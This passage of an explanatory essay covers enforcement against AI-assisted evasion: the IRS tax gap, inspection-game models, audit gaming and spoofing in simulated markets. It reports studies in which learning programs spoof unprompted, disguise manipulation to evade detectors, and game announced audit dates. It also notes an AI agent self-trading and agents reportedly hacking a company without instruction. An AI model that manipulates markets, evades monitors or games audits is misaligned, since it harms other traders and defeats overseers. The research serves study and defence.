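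The tax gap shows how much tax goes unpaid even after enforcement. The IRS projected that Americans would fail to pay $696 billion of their 2022 taxes on time. It expected late payments and enforcement to bring in $90 billion of that, or 13%, raising the share of tax paid from about 85% to 86.9%. Of the $696 billion, $94 billion was tax that people had correctly reported but not paid, so the IRS didn't need a detector to find it.

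These figures understate what enforcement achieves, because some people pay on time for fear of an audit. Judging by them, a better detector alone would recover only part of the missing money. Getting more people to pay voluntarily would bring in more. The IRS estimated that each extra percentage point of voluntary compliance would raise about $46 billion.

### Staff, borders and politics

Most serious cases still need a person to read the file, question the taxpayer and defend the result on appeal. The IRS lost about a quarter of its workforce in the first half of 2025. A better detector can make up for some of this loss. Suppose an office completes 20,000 audits a year and finds unpaid tax in 40% of them, or 8,000. If it loses a quarter of its auditors, it completes 15,000 audits, and finds unpaid tax in 9,000 of them if AI raises the success rate to 60%, but in only 7,500 if AI raises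 it to 50%.

More money can also help enforcers. After Congress gave the IRS more funding in 2022, the agency collected an initial $1.3 billion from high-income taxpayers. But public agencies rarely match private salaries for engineers and tax specialists, while promoters of tax schemes can pay them out of the tax that clients save. Agencies may also spend their money on tools that don't work. Karanicolas recommended that they plan for AI systems to fail, so that they are willing to retire the ones that do.

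An enforcer has less power to compel evidence from abroad. The UK draft would let HMRC demand customer records from anyone who provides services relating to cryptocurrency, without approval from a tribunal or the taxpayer. Recap objected that this would push British taxpayers' data to providers overseas. Recap would have to comply with the rule, but the incentive it describes is real. Governments respond by exchanging data, and HMRC presents several of the changes as a way to meet international standards on exchange. Exchange helps only as far as other countries collect and share the records. The IRS lacks the data to represent foreign activity and digital assets fully in its tax gap projections, so the official figures are less reliable for some of the areas where money is easiest to hide.

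Politicians also decide how much an enforcer knows about its own performance. The IRS had promised yearly updates to its tax gap estimates but delayed the one due in autumn 2025. Its chief executive, Frank Bisignano, questioned how useful the estimates were and said he was reviewing how much of the gap was "addressable". Johnson, who set up the agency's current research programme on underreported tax, said a review might be justified but shouldn't delay publication. Without new estimates, it will be hard to tell whether the loss of auditors has encouraged evasion, or to what extent better software has made up for that loss.

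## The case that neither side wins: what game theory predicts

If a loss of auditors encourages evasion, each remaining audit becomes more likely to find something, which gives the enforcer a reason to audit more. Economists study this mutual adjustment with inspection games, in which one side chooses whether to inspect and the other chooses whether to break the rule. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) traces much of the early research to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to monitor arms control agreements. The two sides usually reach a balance in which some people break the rule, the enforcer inspects some people, and neither side would gain by changing its behaviour. Better technology shifts this balance, but evasion and inspection both continue.

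### The basic game

Suppose a firm gains *g* from a breach. If the enforcer finds the breach, the firm pays a fine *F*, which takes back the gain and adds a penalty. An inspection costs the enforcer *c* and finds a breach, if there is one, with probability *d*. Finding a breach is worth *r* to the enforcer because it stops some harm or recovers some money.

If the enforcer inspects a share *q* of firms, a firm that breaks the rule can expect to make

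*g* − *q* × *d* × *F*

This is zero when *q* = *g* ÷ (*dF*). If a share *p* of firms break the rule, the enforcer can expect each inspection to bring in

*p* × *d* × *r* − *c*

This is zero when *p* = *c* ÷ (*dr*).

At any other rates, one side has a reason to change. If more firms than this broke the rule, every inspection would pay for itself and the enforcer would inspect everyone. Firms would then stop breaking the rule, the enforcer would find nothing and stop inspecting, and breaches would return. Game theorists call the point where neither side has a reason to change a mixed equilibrium, because each side mixes two actions. Nobody has to choose at random for this to make sense. In Kolokoltsov and colleagues' main model, *p* is the share of a large population that breaks the rule, and people switch when they see others doing better.

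In one example, an evader gains $100 by breaking a rule and is fined $1,000 if caught. Each inspection costs the enforcer $20 and has an 80% chance of finding a breach, and each find is worth $400 to the enforcer. Evaders then adopt AI that halves the chance of finding a breach to 40%, and the enforcer responds with AI that halves the cost of an inspection to $10.

| | Before AI | Evaders adopt AI | Enforcer adopts AI too |
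|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an inspection finds a breach | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Cost of an inspection | $20 | $20 | $10 |
| Firms inspected | 12.5% | 25% | 25% |
| Firms breaking the rule | 6.25% | 12.5% | 6.25% |
| Share of breaches found | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Spending on inspections per 1,000 firms | $2,500 | $5,000 | $2,500 |

By the end, breaches and spending are back where they started, but an honest firm is twice as likely to be inspected. If the enforcer had instead bought AI that could detect disguised breaches and restored the 80% chance of catching them, the inspection rate would also have returned to 12.5%.

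The share of breaches found stays at 10%, which is *g* ÷ *F*. An enforcer who reports a steady detection rate may therefore be facing twice as many breaches as before. Evaders make nothing on average in any of the three columns, because any profit would attract more breaches and then more inspections.

The balance holds only while an inspection has a reasonable chance of finding a breach, so evaders can win outright if their AI disguises breaches well enough. In this example, if that chance fell below 10%, a breach would pay even if the enforcer inspected every firm, so every firm would break the rule. Below 5%, inspecting would no longer be worth its cost either.

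### Why higher fines may not reduce breaches

The fine does not appear in the formula for the breach rate. If the fine in the first column of the table doubles to $2,000, inspections fall from 12.5% to 6.25% and breaches stay at 6.25%. A higher fine makes breaches less attractive at first, but the enforcer then finds fewer of them and inspects less, until breaking the rule is as attractive as before.

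In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (1989) used this result to criticise the common habit of treating a criminal's chance of being caught as fixed, which he called the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. A driver deciding whether to speed can't treat the chance of meeting the police like the chance of rain, because the police respond to how many people speed. By the same reasoning, a penalty of nine times the gain makes up for a 10% chance of detection only if the enforcer keeps that chance at 10% after people start to comply.

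The claim drew objections. In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), Bianco argued that the game should be modeled as repeated, since police and drivers meet more than once. Weissing and Ostrom (1991) found that the result holds in some cases and fails in others. It fails in Kolokoltsov and colleagues' basic game because the inspector keeps the fine, so catching a breach is worth more when the fine is higher. Setting *r* equal to *F* in the example gives a breach rate of 2.5% with a $1,000 fine and 1.25% with a $2,000 fine. So whether tougher penalties reduce breaches depends partly on whether the people who decide on inspections benefit from the penalties.

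### Committing to inspect

An enforcer that can credibly promise to inspect at a certain rate does much better. In the first column, inspecting 13% of firms turns the expected profit on a breach into a loss of $4, so no firm breaks the rule. This costs $2.60 per firm. Without the promise, inspections and harm together cost $25 per firm, assuming an undetected breach does $400 of harm. Higher fines also become useful, because with a $2,000 fine, inspecting just over 6.25% of firms is enough to prevent breaches. With the original fine, if evaders' AI halves the chance of finding a breach, the enforcer has to inspect just over 25% of firms, which doubles the inspection cost but still prevents breaches.

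The promise is hard to keep. If it works, everyone complies, inspections find nothing, and whoever sets the budget will be tempted to cut them. A law that fixes the inspection rate, or a budget set for several years, would make the promise more credible.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study an enforcer who commits to an audit policy but has to expect the worst of the people it audits. If several outcomes are possible under the policy, they assume the one that is worst for the enforcer. In their worked example, scaled to dollars, half of a benefit's applicants are entitled to $100 and half to $200. Anyone caught making a false claim for $200 pays $400. An applicant entitled to $100 therefore compares that sum with

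$200 − (audit rate × $400)

Lying pays if the agency audits fewer than 25% of the higher claims. At 24%, every such applicant still lies, and the programme is worth $24 per applicant to the agency after the cost of audits. Raising the rate to 26% makes them all tell the truth and increases that value to $187.

When the audit budget is fixed, whether lying pays depends on how many other applicants are expected to lie. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants, 500 of them entitled to the higher amount of $200, and the agency can afford 240 audits, all spent on $200 claims. If only the entitled 500 claim $200, the agency audits 48% of those claims and lying doesn't pay. If all 1,000 claim it, the agency audits only 24% and lying does pay. Either outcome can sustain itself. With 260 audits, the dishonest outcome can't last, because the agency would audit 26% of claims even if all 1,000 applicants claimed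 $200, and lying wouldn't pay. AI that makes false claims easy to file could move people from the honest outcome to the dishonest one without making any single claim harder to check.

Das and colleagues also prove that a higher penalty or a cheaper audit never leaves a committed enforcer worse off. They show that an enforcer who pays for each audit often gains nothing by adjusting its audit rates to the claims it receives. This holds if larger claims don't carry proportionally larger penalties, as when Virginia makes toll evaders pay the toll plus a fee of up to $100. The result also assumes that the enforcer knows how common each kind of applicant is. An enforcer who doesn't know can learn from experience, and the average loss from its mistakes shrinks toward zero over many rounds.

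In this model, an audit always exposes a false claim. If AI-generated documents let half of the audited false claims pass, the agency would have to audit more than 50% of the higher claims to keep applicants honest.

### Keeping the dates secret

An enforcer can gain by announcing how often it will inspect, but it can still lose if it reveals when. The mathematician Melvin Dresher studied an early version of this problem, in which an inspector must spread a few visits over many periods. The other side can count the visits, so it knows a breach is safe after the last one. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends the game to repeated breaches with different rewards. For example, a state might divert nuclear material bit by bit and gain the most when it has enough for a bomb.

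Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, simulated a firm that reports on the fairness of its AI system in 12 rounds. They based the setting on EU rules that require firms to keep reporting on their systems after release. When the firm exaggerated its results by five percentage points in every round, the regulator caught it at the first audit under all five audit policies tested. When the firm knew the audit dates and reported honestly only on those dates, none of the policies ever caught it. Even the policy of auditing every round after a suspicious result failed, because the audits never found a suspicious result.

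The regulators in the simulation had in effect announced their audit dates. Burnat and Davidson expect that secret dates would help, though they did not test them. Simple arithmetic supports them. If the regulator secretly picks four of the 12 rounds at random, a firm that exaggerates in three rounds has about a 75% chance of being audited in at least one of them. The dates have to stay unpredictable even to a firm that uses AI, which could find a pattern in past audits that people would miss.

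The simulated firm could also escape by basing its report on a smaller sample, which widened the margin of error enough to cover the exaggeration. Requiring a minimum sample size solved that problem but did not stop a firm that knew the dates.

### Watching in order to learn

Most enforcers can't commit to an inspection rate. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026) found in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* that an enforcer's wish to gather data can partly replace a formal commitment.

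In their model, the risk of rule-breaking rises when a new opportunity appears, such as an accounting loophole or software flaw, and stays high until someone closes it or it dies out. The enforcer can't see directly whether the risk is high. Catching a breach proves that it is, and watching without finding one lowers the enforcer's estimate of the risk. When the enforcer stops watching, the estimate drifts back to its long-run average.

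Che and colleagues compared three enforcers. The first ignores the data and always monitors at the same rate. The second uses the data but considers only whether monitoring is worth its cost at that moment. The third also counts the value of what it will learn. In the long run, the second enforcer does no better than the first. Data would save money by revealing periods safe enough to stop monitoring. But the enforcer's estimate of the risk falls only while it monitors, and the second enforcer eases off as soon as monitoring breaks even, so it never discovers those periods. Its breach rate is at least as high as the first enforcer's, and the extra harm cancels what it saves on monitoring.

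The third enforcer keeps watching even when the breaches it expects to catch wouldn't alone justify it. Evaders expect this, so they break the rule less often than they do under the second enforcer. Tsebelis's result also fails here, because higher fines lower the breach rate under the third enforcer, though they leave it unchanged under the first two.

The advantage depends on secrecy. If evaders can see the enforcer's record of detections, they can work out when it is less alert, and all three enforcers end up with the same losses. This is a reason not to publish detailed detection data, although the public needs some of it to judge the enforcer. Even if the enforcer publishes nothing, AI could weaken the secrecy, for example by combining many evaders' observations of blocked payments or frozen accounts. The model also assumes that each chance to evade goes to a different person who, unlike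 a professional gang, has no reason to think about the enforcer's future behaviour.

Reports from victims or whistleblowers reduce the problem because they let the enforcer learn about some breaches even when it isn't watching. Even short-sighted use of the data can then work better than ignoring it.

Che and colleagues open with a New York City programme that used data to find buildings illegally divided into small flats. Before the programme, inspectors found conditions bad enough to order people out in 13% of the cases they followed up, and under it that rose to more than 70%. Inspectors wasted far fewer visits, but these figures don't measure whether landlords created fewer illegal flats.

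### When the evader can redesign

In many real cases, catching a breach doesn't end it, because the evader can redesign it. Jin and colleagues add this option to the inspection game, at a cost to the evader. In their model, the regulator chooses its detection technology in advance, and sanctions are capped, so it can't raise them until every violation becomes unprofitable.

The model has three equilibria, each a pattern of behaviour that neither side would want to change given the current situation:

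- Full compliance: the firm never starts.
- Harm until recognition: the firm breaks the rule until the regulator recognises the practice, then stops.
- Persistent redesign: the firm pays for a new version after each sanction and continues.

A simplified version with invented numbers gives the same three outcomes. A firm earns $100,000 a month from a violation. Each month the regulator has some chance *m* of recognising it, so a version lasts 1 ÷ *m* months on average. Recognition costs the firm a $400,000 sanction, and a redesign costs $600,000. Another version is worth launching only if its expected earnings exceed the redesign cost and the next sanction together:

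$100,000 ÷ *m* > $600,000 + $400,000

This is true when *m* is below 10%. Starting takes no redesign, so it pays if $100,000 ÷ *m* exceeds $400,000, which is true when *m* is below 25%. If *m* is between 10% and 25%, the firm starts but doesn't return after a sanction.

If AI cuts the cost of a redesign to $100,000, the firm will keep returning unless the regulator raises *m* above 20%, twice the earlier figure.

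| Monthly chance of recognition | Redesign costs $600,000 | Redesign costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | constant harm, 0.6 cases a year | constant harm, 0.6 cases a year |
| 9% | constant harm, 1.1 cases a year | constant harm, 1.1 cases a year |
| 12.5% | one case, about 8 months of harm | constant harm, 1.5 cases a year |
| 22% | one case, about 4.5 months of harm | one case, about 4.5 months of harm |
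| 30% | no harm | no harm |

The first two rows illustrate Jin and colleagues' main warning, that investment in monitoring changes the firm's behaviour only if it crosses the threshold. A regulator that improves its monitoring from 5% to 9% handles almost twice as many cases, but the public suffers just as much harm as before. When the evader's AI makes redesign cheaper, each new version pays for itself sooner, so the regulator has to recognise versions sooner and the threshold rises. Jin and colleagues also find that when people have to review every flag and there are too few reviewers, avoiding false alarms, which take up reviewers' time, matters as much as improving detection.

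Because of this threshold, a regulator with enough staff to reach 9% in two markets might do better to reach 18% in one of them, at least while redesign is expensive. Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe a similar result by Avenhaus and Kilgour for an inspector with two targets. The inspector should concentrate on one target, chosen at random, if each extra unit of effort raises the chance of detection by more than the last, and should spread the effort across both if the gains diminish.

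Regulators can also make redesign more expensive. If a rule covers "substantially similar" deals, as the IRS's easement regulation does, a promoter can't escape it with a small change. *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI* applies the threshold argument to phishing, robocalls and investment scams as well as competition law, but argues that frustration with slow, case-by-case enforcement doesn't automatically justify broad rules made in advance, and that existing agencies should learn new patterns faster. Both approaches work in the simplified model, because broad rules raise the cost of redesign and faster learning raises *m*. Faster learning has the advantage of putting no new duties on honest firms.

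### What the models leave out

These models fit evasion better than avoidance. Someone who uses a gap in a tax law often risks little more than having to pay the tax after all. If those caught only have to repay what they gained, and each inspection has an 80% chance of detecting the scheme, a $100 scheme still makes $20 on average even if the enforcer inspects everyone. Inspections alone can't deter this kind of avoidance, so the outcome depends largely on whether legislators and courts close the gap.

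The basic game also assumes that both sides know the chance of detection and have had time to adjust to it. Enforcers rarely know how many breaches they miss, and AI may change the chance of detection again before either side has adjusted. The results then describe which way each side is moving, but actual inspection and breach rates could stay far from the predicted ones. Most of the models also treat the rule as fixed and consider one kind of breach at a time, although evaders may switch to another kind when the first is well policed.

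Enforcers can't tell from their ordinary statistics which of Jin and colleagues' three equilibria they are in. A low number of detected cases could mean that everyone is complying or that evaders have learned to avoid the detector. Random audits, like those in the Danish tax experiment, can distinguish the two because they don't rely on the detector. Surveys of victims can do the same for fraud.

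An enforcer would need to follow the same people and schemes over time to tell harm until recognition from persistent redesign. In the first case, a practice fades soon after the first sanctions, and those who used it don't come back with a variant. If they do come back, the caseload grows as monitoring improves while independently measured harm stays level, which is persistent redesign. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* uses a simulation that records every firm's actions, profit and distance from the legal limit, so it is possible to check directly whether a strategy persists. Real agencies usually file cases separately and have no measure of the harm they missed. A cluster of firms just inside a limit may be a sign of redesign, but cautious firms that obey the rule could produce the same pattern.

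Even a well-documented case like the easement deals is hard to classify. The deals grew after the IRS's 2016 notice, which doesn't look like harm until recognition, but the notice imposed no sanction on the deals themselves, so promoters could continue without redesigning anything. The later switch to donating land looks more like redesign, but it is unclear how many promoters switched.

The investment threshold would also be hard to observe. Each firm has its own threshold because redesign costs differ, so total harm could fall gradually as monitoring improves even if every firm behaves as the model predicts. A better test would compare firms. When an agency strengthens its monitoring, firms with high redesign costs should stop first, while those that can cheaply generate new versions with AI should continue.

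## Market surveillance and high-speed trading: does hiding a breach destroy its profit?

An evader who can easily redesign a breach has a reason to keep going, so the profit left once the breach looks innocent matters a lot. Researchers have tried to measure how much profit disguise removes from spoofing, which is placing misleading orders that one intends to cancel. In a 2020 simulation, disguise soon eliminated all the profit that spoofing had added. In a November 2026 simulation, a disguised spoofer kept about 81% of the gain in one setting. Much of the difference comes from the kind of detector the spoofer had to get past.

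### How spoofing works

An exchange keeps a list of the offers to buy or sell a share that nobody has yet accepted. This list is the order book. Here is a small one, before and after a spoofer adds a fake order to buy 5,000 shares:

| | Shares before | Shares with the fake order |
|---|---|---|
| Offers to sell at $10.03 | 500 | 500 |
| Offers to sell at $10.02 | 400 | 400 |
| Offers to buy at $10.00 | 400 | 400 |
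| Offers to buy at $9.99 | 500 | 5,500 |

The spoofer owns 400 shares and could sell them at once for $10.00 each, but uses the fake order to try to get a better price. That order is behind other people's offers to buy 900 shares, so it probably won't trade.

Many trading programs compare the two sides of the book to predict the next price. If *B* is the number of shares on the buying side and *S* the number on the selling side, a common measure is

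imbalance = (*B* − *S*) ÷ (*B* + *S*)

The fake order raises the imbalance from 0 to 5,000 ÷ 6,800, or about 0.74. Programs that take this as a sign of real demand raise their own offers, say to $10.04. The spoofer sells the 400 shares at that price, cancels the fake order and makes $16 more than an honest sale would have brought. Whoever paid $10.04 loses money when the price falls back.

A gain of $16 is small, but a computer can repeat the trick all day. High-frequency traders use programs that place and cancel orders within a tiny fraction of a second. *Market Manipulation* (Wang and Wellman, 2020) reproduces an example from the UK's financial regulator in which a trader allegedly used fake sell orders to buy at a low price, then fake buy orders to sell at a higher one. The whole sequence took 0.6 seconds.

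Neither speed nor cancelling is suspicious in itself, because market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell at the same time and earn the difference in price, cancel and replace their offers whenever the price moves. A spoofer can try to look like a market maker, but this reduces the profit. A fake order of 500 shares instead of 5,000 would raise the imbalance to only 0.22. If the price moved in proportion, the spoofer would gain under $5 instead of $16. A spoofer who copied a market maker fully, by offering equal amounts on both sides, would create no imbalance and so would not mislead anyone.

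### The ban and its enforcement

In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the US Congress banned spoofing in futures and other derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else). *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) quotes the legal definition, "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The definition covers an intention rather than a particular pattern of orders, so a spoofer can't escape it by changing the pattern. For shares, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) relies on older, more general bans on manipulation.

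The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives, can impose large penalties. In 2020 it filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases, according to Byrd, including a record $920 million settlement with the bank JPMorgan Chase. Spoofers can also go to prison. Michael Coscia, the first person convicted under the spoofing ban, received a three-year sentence in 2016. A programmer had testified that Coscia asked for software that would act like a decoy.

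Exchanges do most of the daily monitoring. CFTC chairman Michael Selig described them as the "first line of defence" and his own agency as the second, according to FIA, the futures industry's trade association. An exchange can see which member firm sent each order, and its software searches the records for known patterns. But the exchange may see only part of a scheme, because a trader can mislead people in one market and profit in another. In June, Haque (2026) reported in *Trading desks urged to bolster cross-market surveillance* that AI could help track abuse across instruments and venues.

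That depends on someone holding the combined records. In US share markets, those records are in the consolidated audit trail, a database of orders from all the exchanges. The SEC is considering scrapping it in its current form and overseeing trading directly, according to Law360's *SEC's Atkins Floats Takeover Of Key Market Surveillance Tool* (August 2026).

In 2019, the Nasdaq exchange announced an AI surveillance system trained on past trading and known forms of abuse, according to Wang and Wellman. Regulators have since adopted AI surveillance too. *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reported in December that agencies were using AI to monitor communications and how much firms stand to lose if prices move. ForkLog's *CFTC Utilizes AI to Detect Insider Trading* describes tools that analyse trading patterns and help the agency decide where to investigate further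 or whom to subpoena. The CFTC was still building such tools in October, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*.

The CFTC's enforcement director listed spoofing among his priorities in March, according to Clifford Chance's *CFTC Enforcement Director Outlines Enforcement Priorities, Addresses Prediction Market Insider Trading* (2026). But we can't tell from officials' descriptions of their own tools how much spoofing the tools catch, or whether spoofers who adapt still make money. The best evidence on those questions comes from simulated markets, where researchers know who is manipulating.

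### A simulation in which disguise removed the profit

Wang and Wellman set a program that disguises manipulation against a program that detects it. They began with a simulated market and a simple manipulator, which bought shares, placed large misleading orders to push up the price, and then sold. In half the sessions it did the reverse. They ran the same sessions with a control trader that bought and sold on the same plan but placed no misleading orders. They also recorded what a market maker would have done in the same conditions.

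The disguising program was a neural network that took the manipulator's orders and rewrote them. The researchers trained it to minimise the sum of two quantities:

- how easily the detector could tell the rewritten orders from a market maker's;
- how far the rewritten orders differed from the original ones.

The second quantity was there to preserve the manipulation, on the assumption that orders similar to the original would still mislead people.

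The contest then went in rounds. A detector learned to recognise the original manipulation, and the disguising program learned to fool it. The researchers retrained the detector on both the original and the disguised orders, and the disguising program had to start again. After three rounds, they tested each version on 2,048 sets of orders held out of training.

| Trader | Payoff | Compared with control | Effect on price | Caught by previous detector | Caught after retraining |
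|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control, no manipulation | 324 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Original manipulator | 411 | +87 | 1.00 | – | 100% |
| First disguise | 362 | +38 | 0.50 | 0.6% | 100% |
| Second disguise | 310 | −14 | 0.30 | 0% | 100% |
| Third disguise | 303 | −21 | 0.22 | 0% | 100% |

Most of the original manipulator's payoff came from ordinary trading, which earned the control trader 324. Manipulation added 87. The first disguise reduced that gain by 49, more than half, and the second eliminated it. The last two disguised manipulators earned slightly less than the control trader, but the differences weren't statistically significant, so it is safer to say they gained nothing than to say they lost.

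The disguises failed for two reasons. They moved the price less and less, and by the third round their effect was close to the 0.15 that an honest market maker scored on the same measure. Their misleading orders also began to trade by accident. The original manipulator had no accidental trades while misleading the market, but the third disguise had about six for every ten times it acted.

These results favour the enforcer even though every disguise got past the existing detector. An enforcer doesn't have to stop each new version immediately if the next one won't be worth using. But the first disguise was profitable until the researchers retrained the detector. An exchange that never retrained would have left the manipulator with 38 of the original 87.

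Some of the measured loss may come from how the researchers chose their sessions. They kept 10,944 sets of orders from 30,000 simulation runs, leaving out those in which the original manipulator bought nothing or failed to move the price by at least ten ticks (a tick is the smallest step a price can take). This favored the original strategy over any variation on it. A bigger limitation is that the researchers trained the disguising program to resemble a market maker while changing as little as possible, but never to make money. Wang and Wellman left open whether a cleverer disguise could keep more of the manipulation's effect.

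### A simulation in which disguise was cheap

In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested an evader that pursued the gain directly. Their search program tried 80 trading strategies at a time in a simulated market and scored each by its gain from moving the price, minus a heavy penalty for setting off an alarm. The detector used written rules to flag suspicious conduct, such as cancelling an unusually large order soon after trading in the opposite direction.

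The researchers ran 24 of these searches under different market conditions and trading limits, then tested each winning strategy in 100 new sessions. None of the 2,400 sessions set off an alarm. In a setting where prices responded strongly to the order book, a simple manipulator gained 12.06 units a session and set off an alarm in every session. The strategy the search found for that setting gained 9.78 units, or 81% as much.

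The gain was smaller when the researchers based the price response on real trading in Intel and Microsoft shares on one day in 2012. The disguises found in the first searches preserved 46% and 48% of the simple manipulator's gain. More thorough searches raised this to roughly 77% and 86%, though on partly different test sessions. So how much profit the disguise sacrificed depended on how hard the evader searched for a good one, and AI makes that kind of search easier.

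Even with these gains, the strategies lost money overall, between about 16 and 25 units a session in most settings, because they paid other traders' asking prices to trade immediately. Misleading orders only made the loss smaller. They would help someone who had to trade anyway, like the owner of the 400 shares in the example, but the study doesn't show that spoofing under these rules would be profitable on its own.

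Nandi and colleagues also tried a learned detector, a simple statistical model that weighed seven features of a trader's behaviour in a session. It caught all 2,400 sessions that the written rules had missed. But it also flagged 15 of 100 sessions of a large, legitimate market maker, which often replaced its offers. It flagged none of 400 sessions by four other kinds of honest trader. In a market where manipulation is rare, investigators could spend much of their time on false alarms from one busy firm.

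A third detector compared how many orders a trader placed and cancelled with how many were executed. It did worse on both measures, catching 76% of the manipulative sessions and flagging 22 of the market maker's 100.

The learned detector's perfect score is partly due to how it was tested. The researchers trained it on the same general type of strategy that it then caught, and it relied most on one behavior that all these strategies shared. Manipulators who don't behave that way might escape it.

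### Why the two results differ

The two studies' first results are similar, although their headline numbers differ. Wang and Wellman's first disguise kept 44% of the gain from manipulation (38 of 87), close to what the first searches in *TradeGauntlet* kept for Intel and Microsoft. The results then diverge because Wang and Wellman retrained their detector, while the written rules in *TradeGauntlet* never changed. Nandi and colleagues ran a new search for a strategy that could get past the learned detector, the written rules and the order count together, and found none.

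Written rules are easier to evade because an evader can stay just outside an exact limit and change little else, as with the threshold for easement deals. A learned detector weighs several features together, so the evader may have to give up more of what makes manipulation work. But it can also flag honest firms whose trading looks similar. Wang and Wellman's detector did not flag any, but it had to recognise only one kind of market maker.

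Calm markets also made evasion easier in *TradeGauntlet*. When the researchers replaced the simulated price movements with real ones, strategies that had never set off an alarm did so in 16 to 23 of 30 sessions. New searches on the real price movements found strategies that set off alarms in only three or four sessions, but their gains were often much smaller. In the setting where the evader had kept 81% of its gain, avoiding alarms on real prices cut the gain by about 70%. The gain hardly changed for Microsoft, and the researchers could no longer detect any gain for Intel.

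Both studies also depend on how prices respond to misleading orders, which nobody has measured well. Nandi and colleagues assumed in most settings that a larger imbalance moves the price more. They checked this in a separate simulator with more than 1,100 traders, where prices moved only because the traders reacted. An order six times as large moved the price no further. If real markets behave like this, large fake orders earn less than *TradeGauntlet* suggests, and a spoofer who switches to smaller ones loses very little profit, far less than the drop from $16 to $5 in the earlier example.

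### Blocking orders in advance

A broker or exchange can reduce the gain from spoofing without detecting it by limiting how much any trader can display at once. In *TradeGauntlet*, a cap of twice the normal quantity at the best prices cut the largest gains the searches found by roughly 40%. A cap of half that size cut them by roughly 60% or more, but it almost shut out two of the five honest traders.

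Such a cap can also make a detector look better than it is. If an exchange rejects any display above twice the normal quantity, and its detector raises an alarm only at three times the normal quantity, the detector will never raise an alarm, whatever traders do. Nandi and colleagues proved this for their own cap and one of their rules. A lack of alarms may therefore show only that the exchange's limits work.

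### When an algorithm learns to spoof unasked

The ban depends on intent, and some trading programs may spoof without anyone intending it. Byrd tested this by training a program with reinforcement learning in a simulated market. The program could buy, sell, place offers slightly below the market price, cancel them, or wait. Byrd rewarded it only for profit and never showed it an example of spoofing, but it still learned to spoof.

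Byrd then tried to prevent this by using a spoofing detector during training. One version of the program earned a smaller reward for a profitable sale if the detector rated its recent orders as suspicious. Another was made less likely to choose actions that would make its recent orders look suspicious. The table gives average results per simulated trading day. The spoofing score runs from 0 to 1, and the last column covers traders who use the order book to predict prices.

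| Program | Profit | Spoofing score | Loss of traders who read the order book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, hand-written | $517 | 0.00 | $1,654 |
| Learning, no guidance | $61,764 | 0.76 | $756,587 |
| Learning, reduced rewards | $19,987 | 0.07 | $86,130 |
| Learning, guided choice of actions | $21,871 | 0.04 | $83,964 |

Byrd concluded that the guided programs stayed profitable without learning to spoof. But traders who read the order book lost about fifty times as much to the guided programs as to the honest one (last column), which is a reason to doubt that conclusion. The guided programs may have found a legitimate way to use the extra actions, or a form of manipulation that the detector didn't recognise. Wang and Wellman also produced their disguises by training a program against a detector. Byrd acknowledged that guidance can prevent only what the detector recognises. Taking away the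 program's ability to cancel orders was safer because it then couldn't spoof at all, but it earned only about $400 a day.

AI agents based on language models have so far behaved differently in the one comparable test. Nandi and colleagues gave two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, legitimate trading tasks. Neither set off an alarm for spoofing. But when Sonnet acted as a market maker with no limits on its orders, it traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions, which can look like wash trading, a way of faking market activity. A one-sentence reminder about proper conduct reduced this to 2 of 30. Sonnet also refused all 240 requests to search for strategies that would escape the detectors. One model's refusal offers limited protection, since an ordinary search program had already found such strategies.

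### Proving intent

In the Coscia case, a witness could describe what the trader had asked for. Even without a witness, a court can read the code of a hand-written program and may find an instruction to cancel orders before they trade. A learning program contains no such instruction, only numbers that make some actions more likely than others, and its builders may have asked for nothing but profit. Byrd notes that the CFTC's guidance excludes reckless trading from its definition of spoofing, so a firm whose program spoofs by accident may not have broken the ban and may have no need to hide what the program did.

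This would also reward firms for not looking closely at what their programs do. Barr, Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman put the wider worry into the title of an article, *The Coming Failure of Manipulation Law?*

Proof of intent may not be enough either. In November 2018 the CFTC lost a case against the trading firm DRW and its founder, Don Wilson, over alleged manipulation through orders that were not otherwise illegal. Fletcher (2019) explains in *Legitimate Yet Manipulative* that the court rejected the agency's argument from intent because the agency had not also proved that the conduct produced an artificial price. She considers the agency's focus on intent inherently flawed in such cases. The case did not involve spoofing, but prosecutors could face the same difficulty if they had to rely on general manipulation law because nobody intended to cancel the orders.

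Simulations could help prove that misleading orders affected prices. Wang and Wellman ran the same market with and without such orders, so they could attribute the difference in price to them. An investigator could run a seized trading program in a similar way. A court would still have to accept that the simulated market was realistic enough, and the two studies' disagreements show how disputable that is.

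Another approach is to hold firms responsible for supervising their programs. In the law article *Do Automated Trading Systems Dream of Manipulating the Price*, Scopino (2016), a CFTC lawyer writing in a personal capacity, considers claims under an existing CFTC rule against failing to supervise. Such a claim would depend on what the firm did to control its software, not on whether anyone meant to spoof. Byrd suggested that regulators could recommend or require that firms run several detectors on their own trading programs. That would give a court something definite to check, although a firm could meet the requirement with detectors it knew its program could evade.

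The question has become more urgent as brokers begin to let AI agents trade for their customers. In September 2026 the lawyer Joseph Hall, in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, asked what could replace proof of a guilty state of mind when no person is behind a financial crime. He was responding to a hack that OpenAI's agents had carried out on another company without human instruction. In October, Selig asked who is accountable for software that trades cryptocurrency for its users, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents*. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reported that he was asking the industry for ideas on how to respond to AI in derivatives markets.

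### What real data could settle

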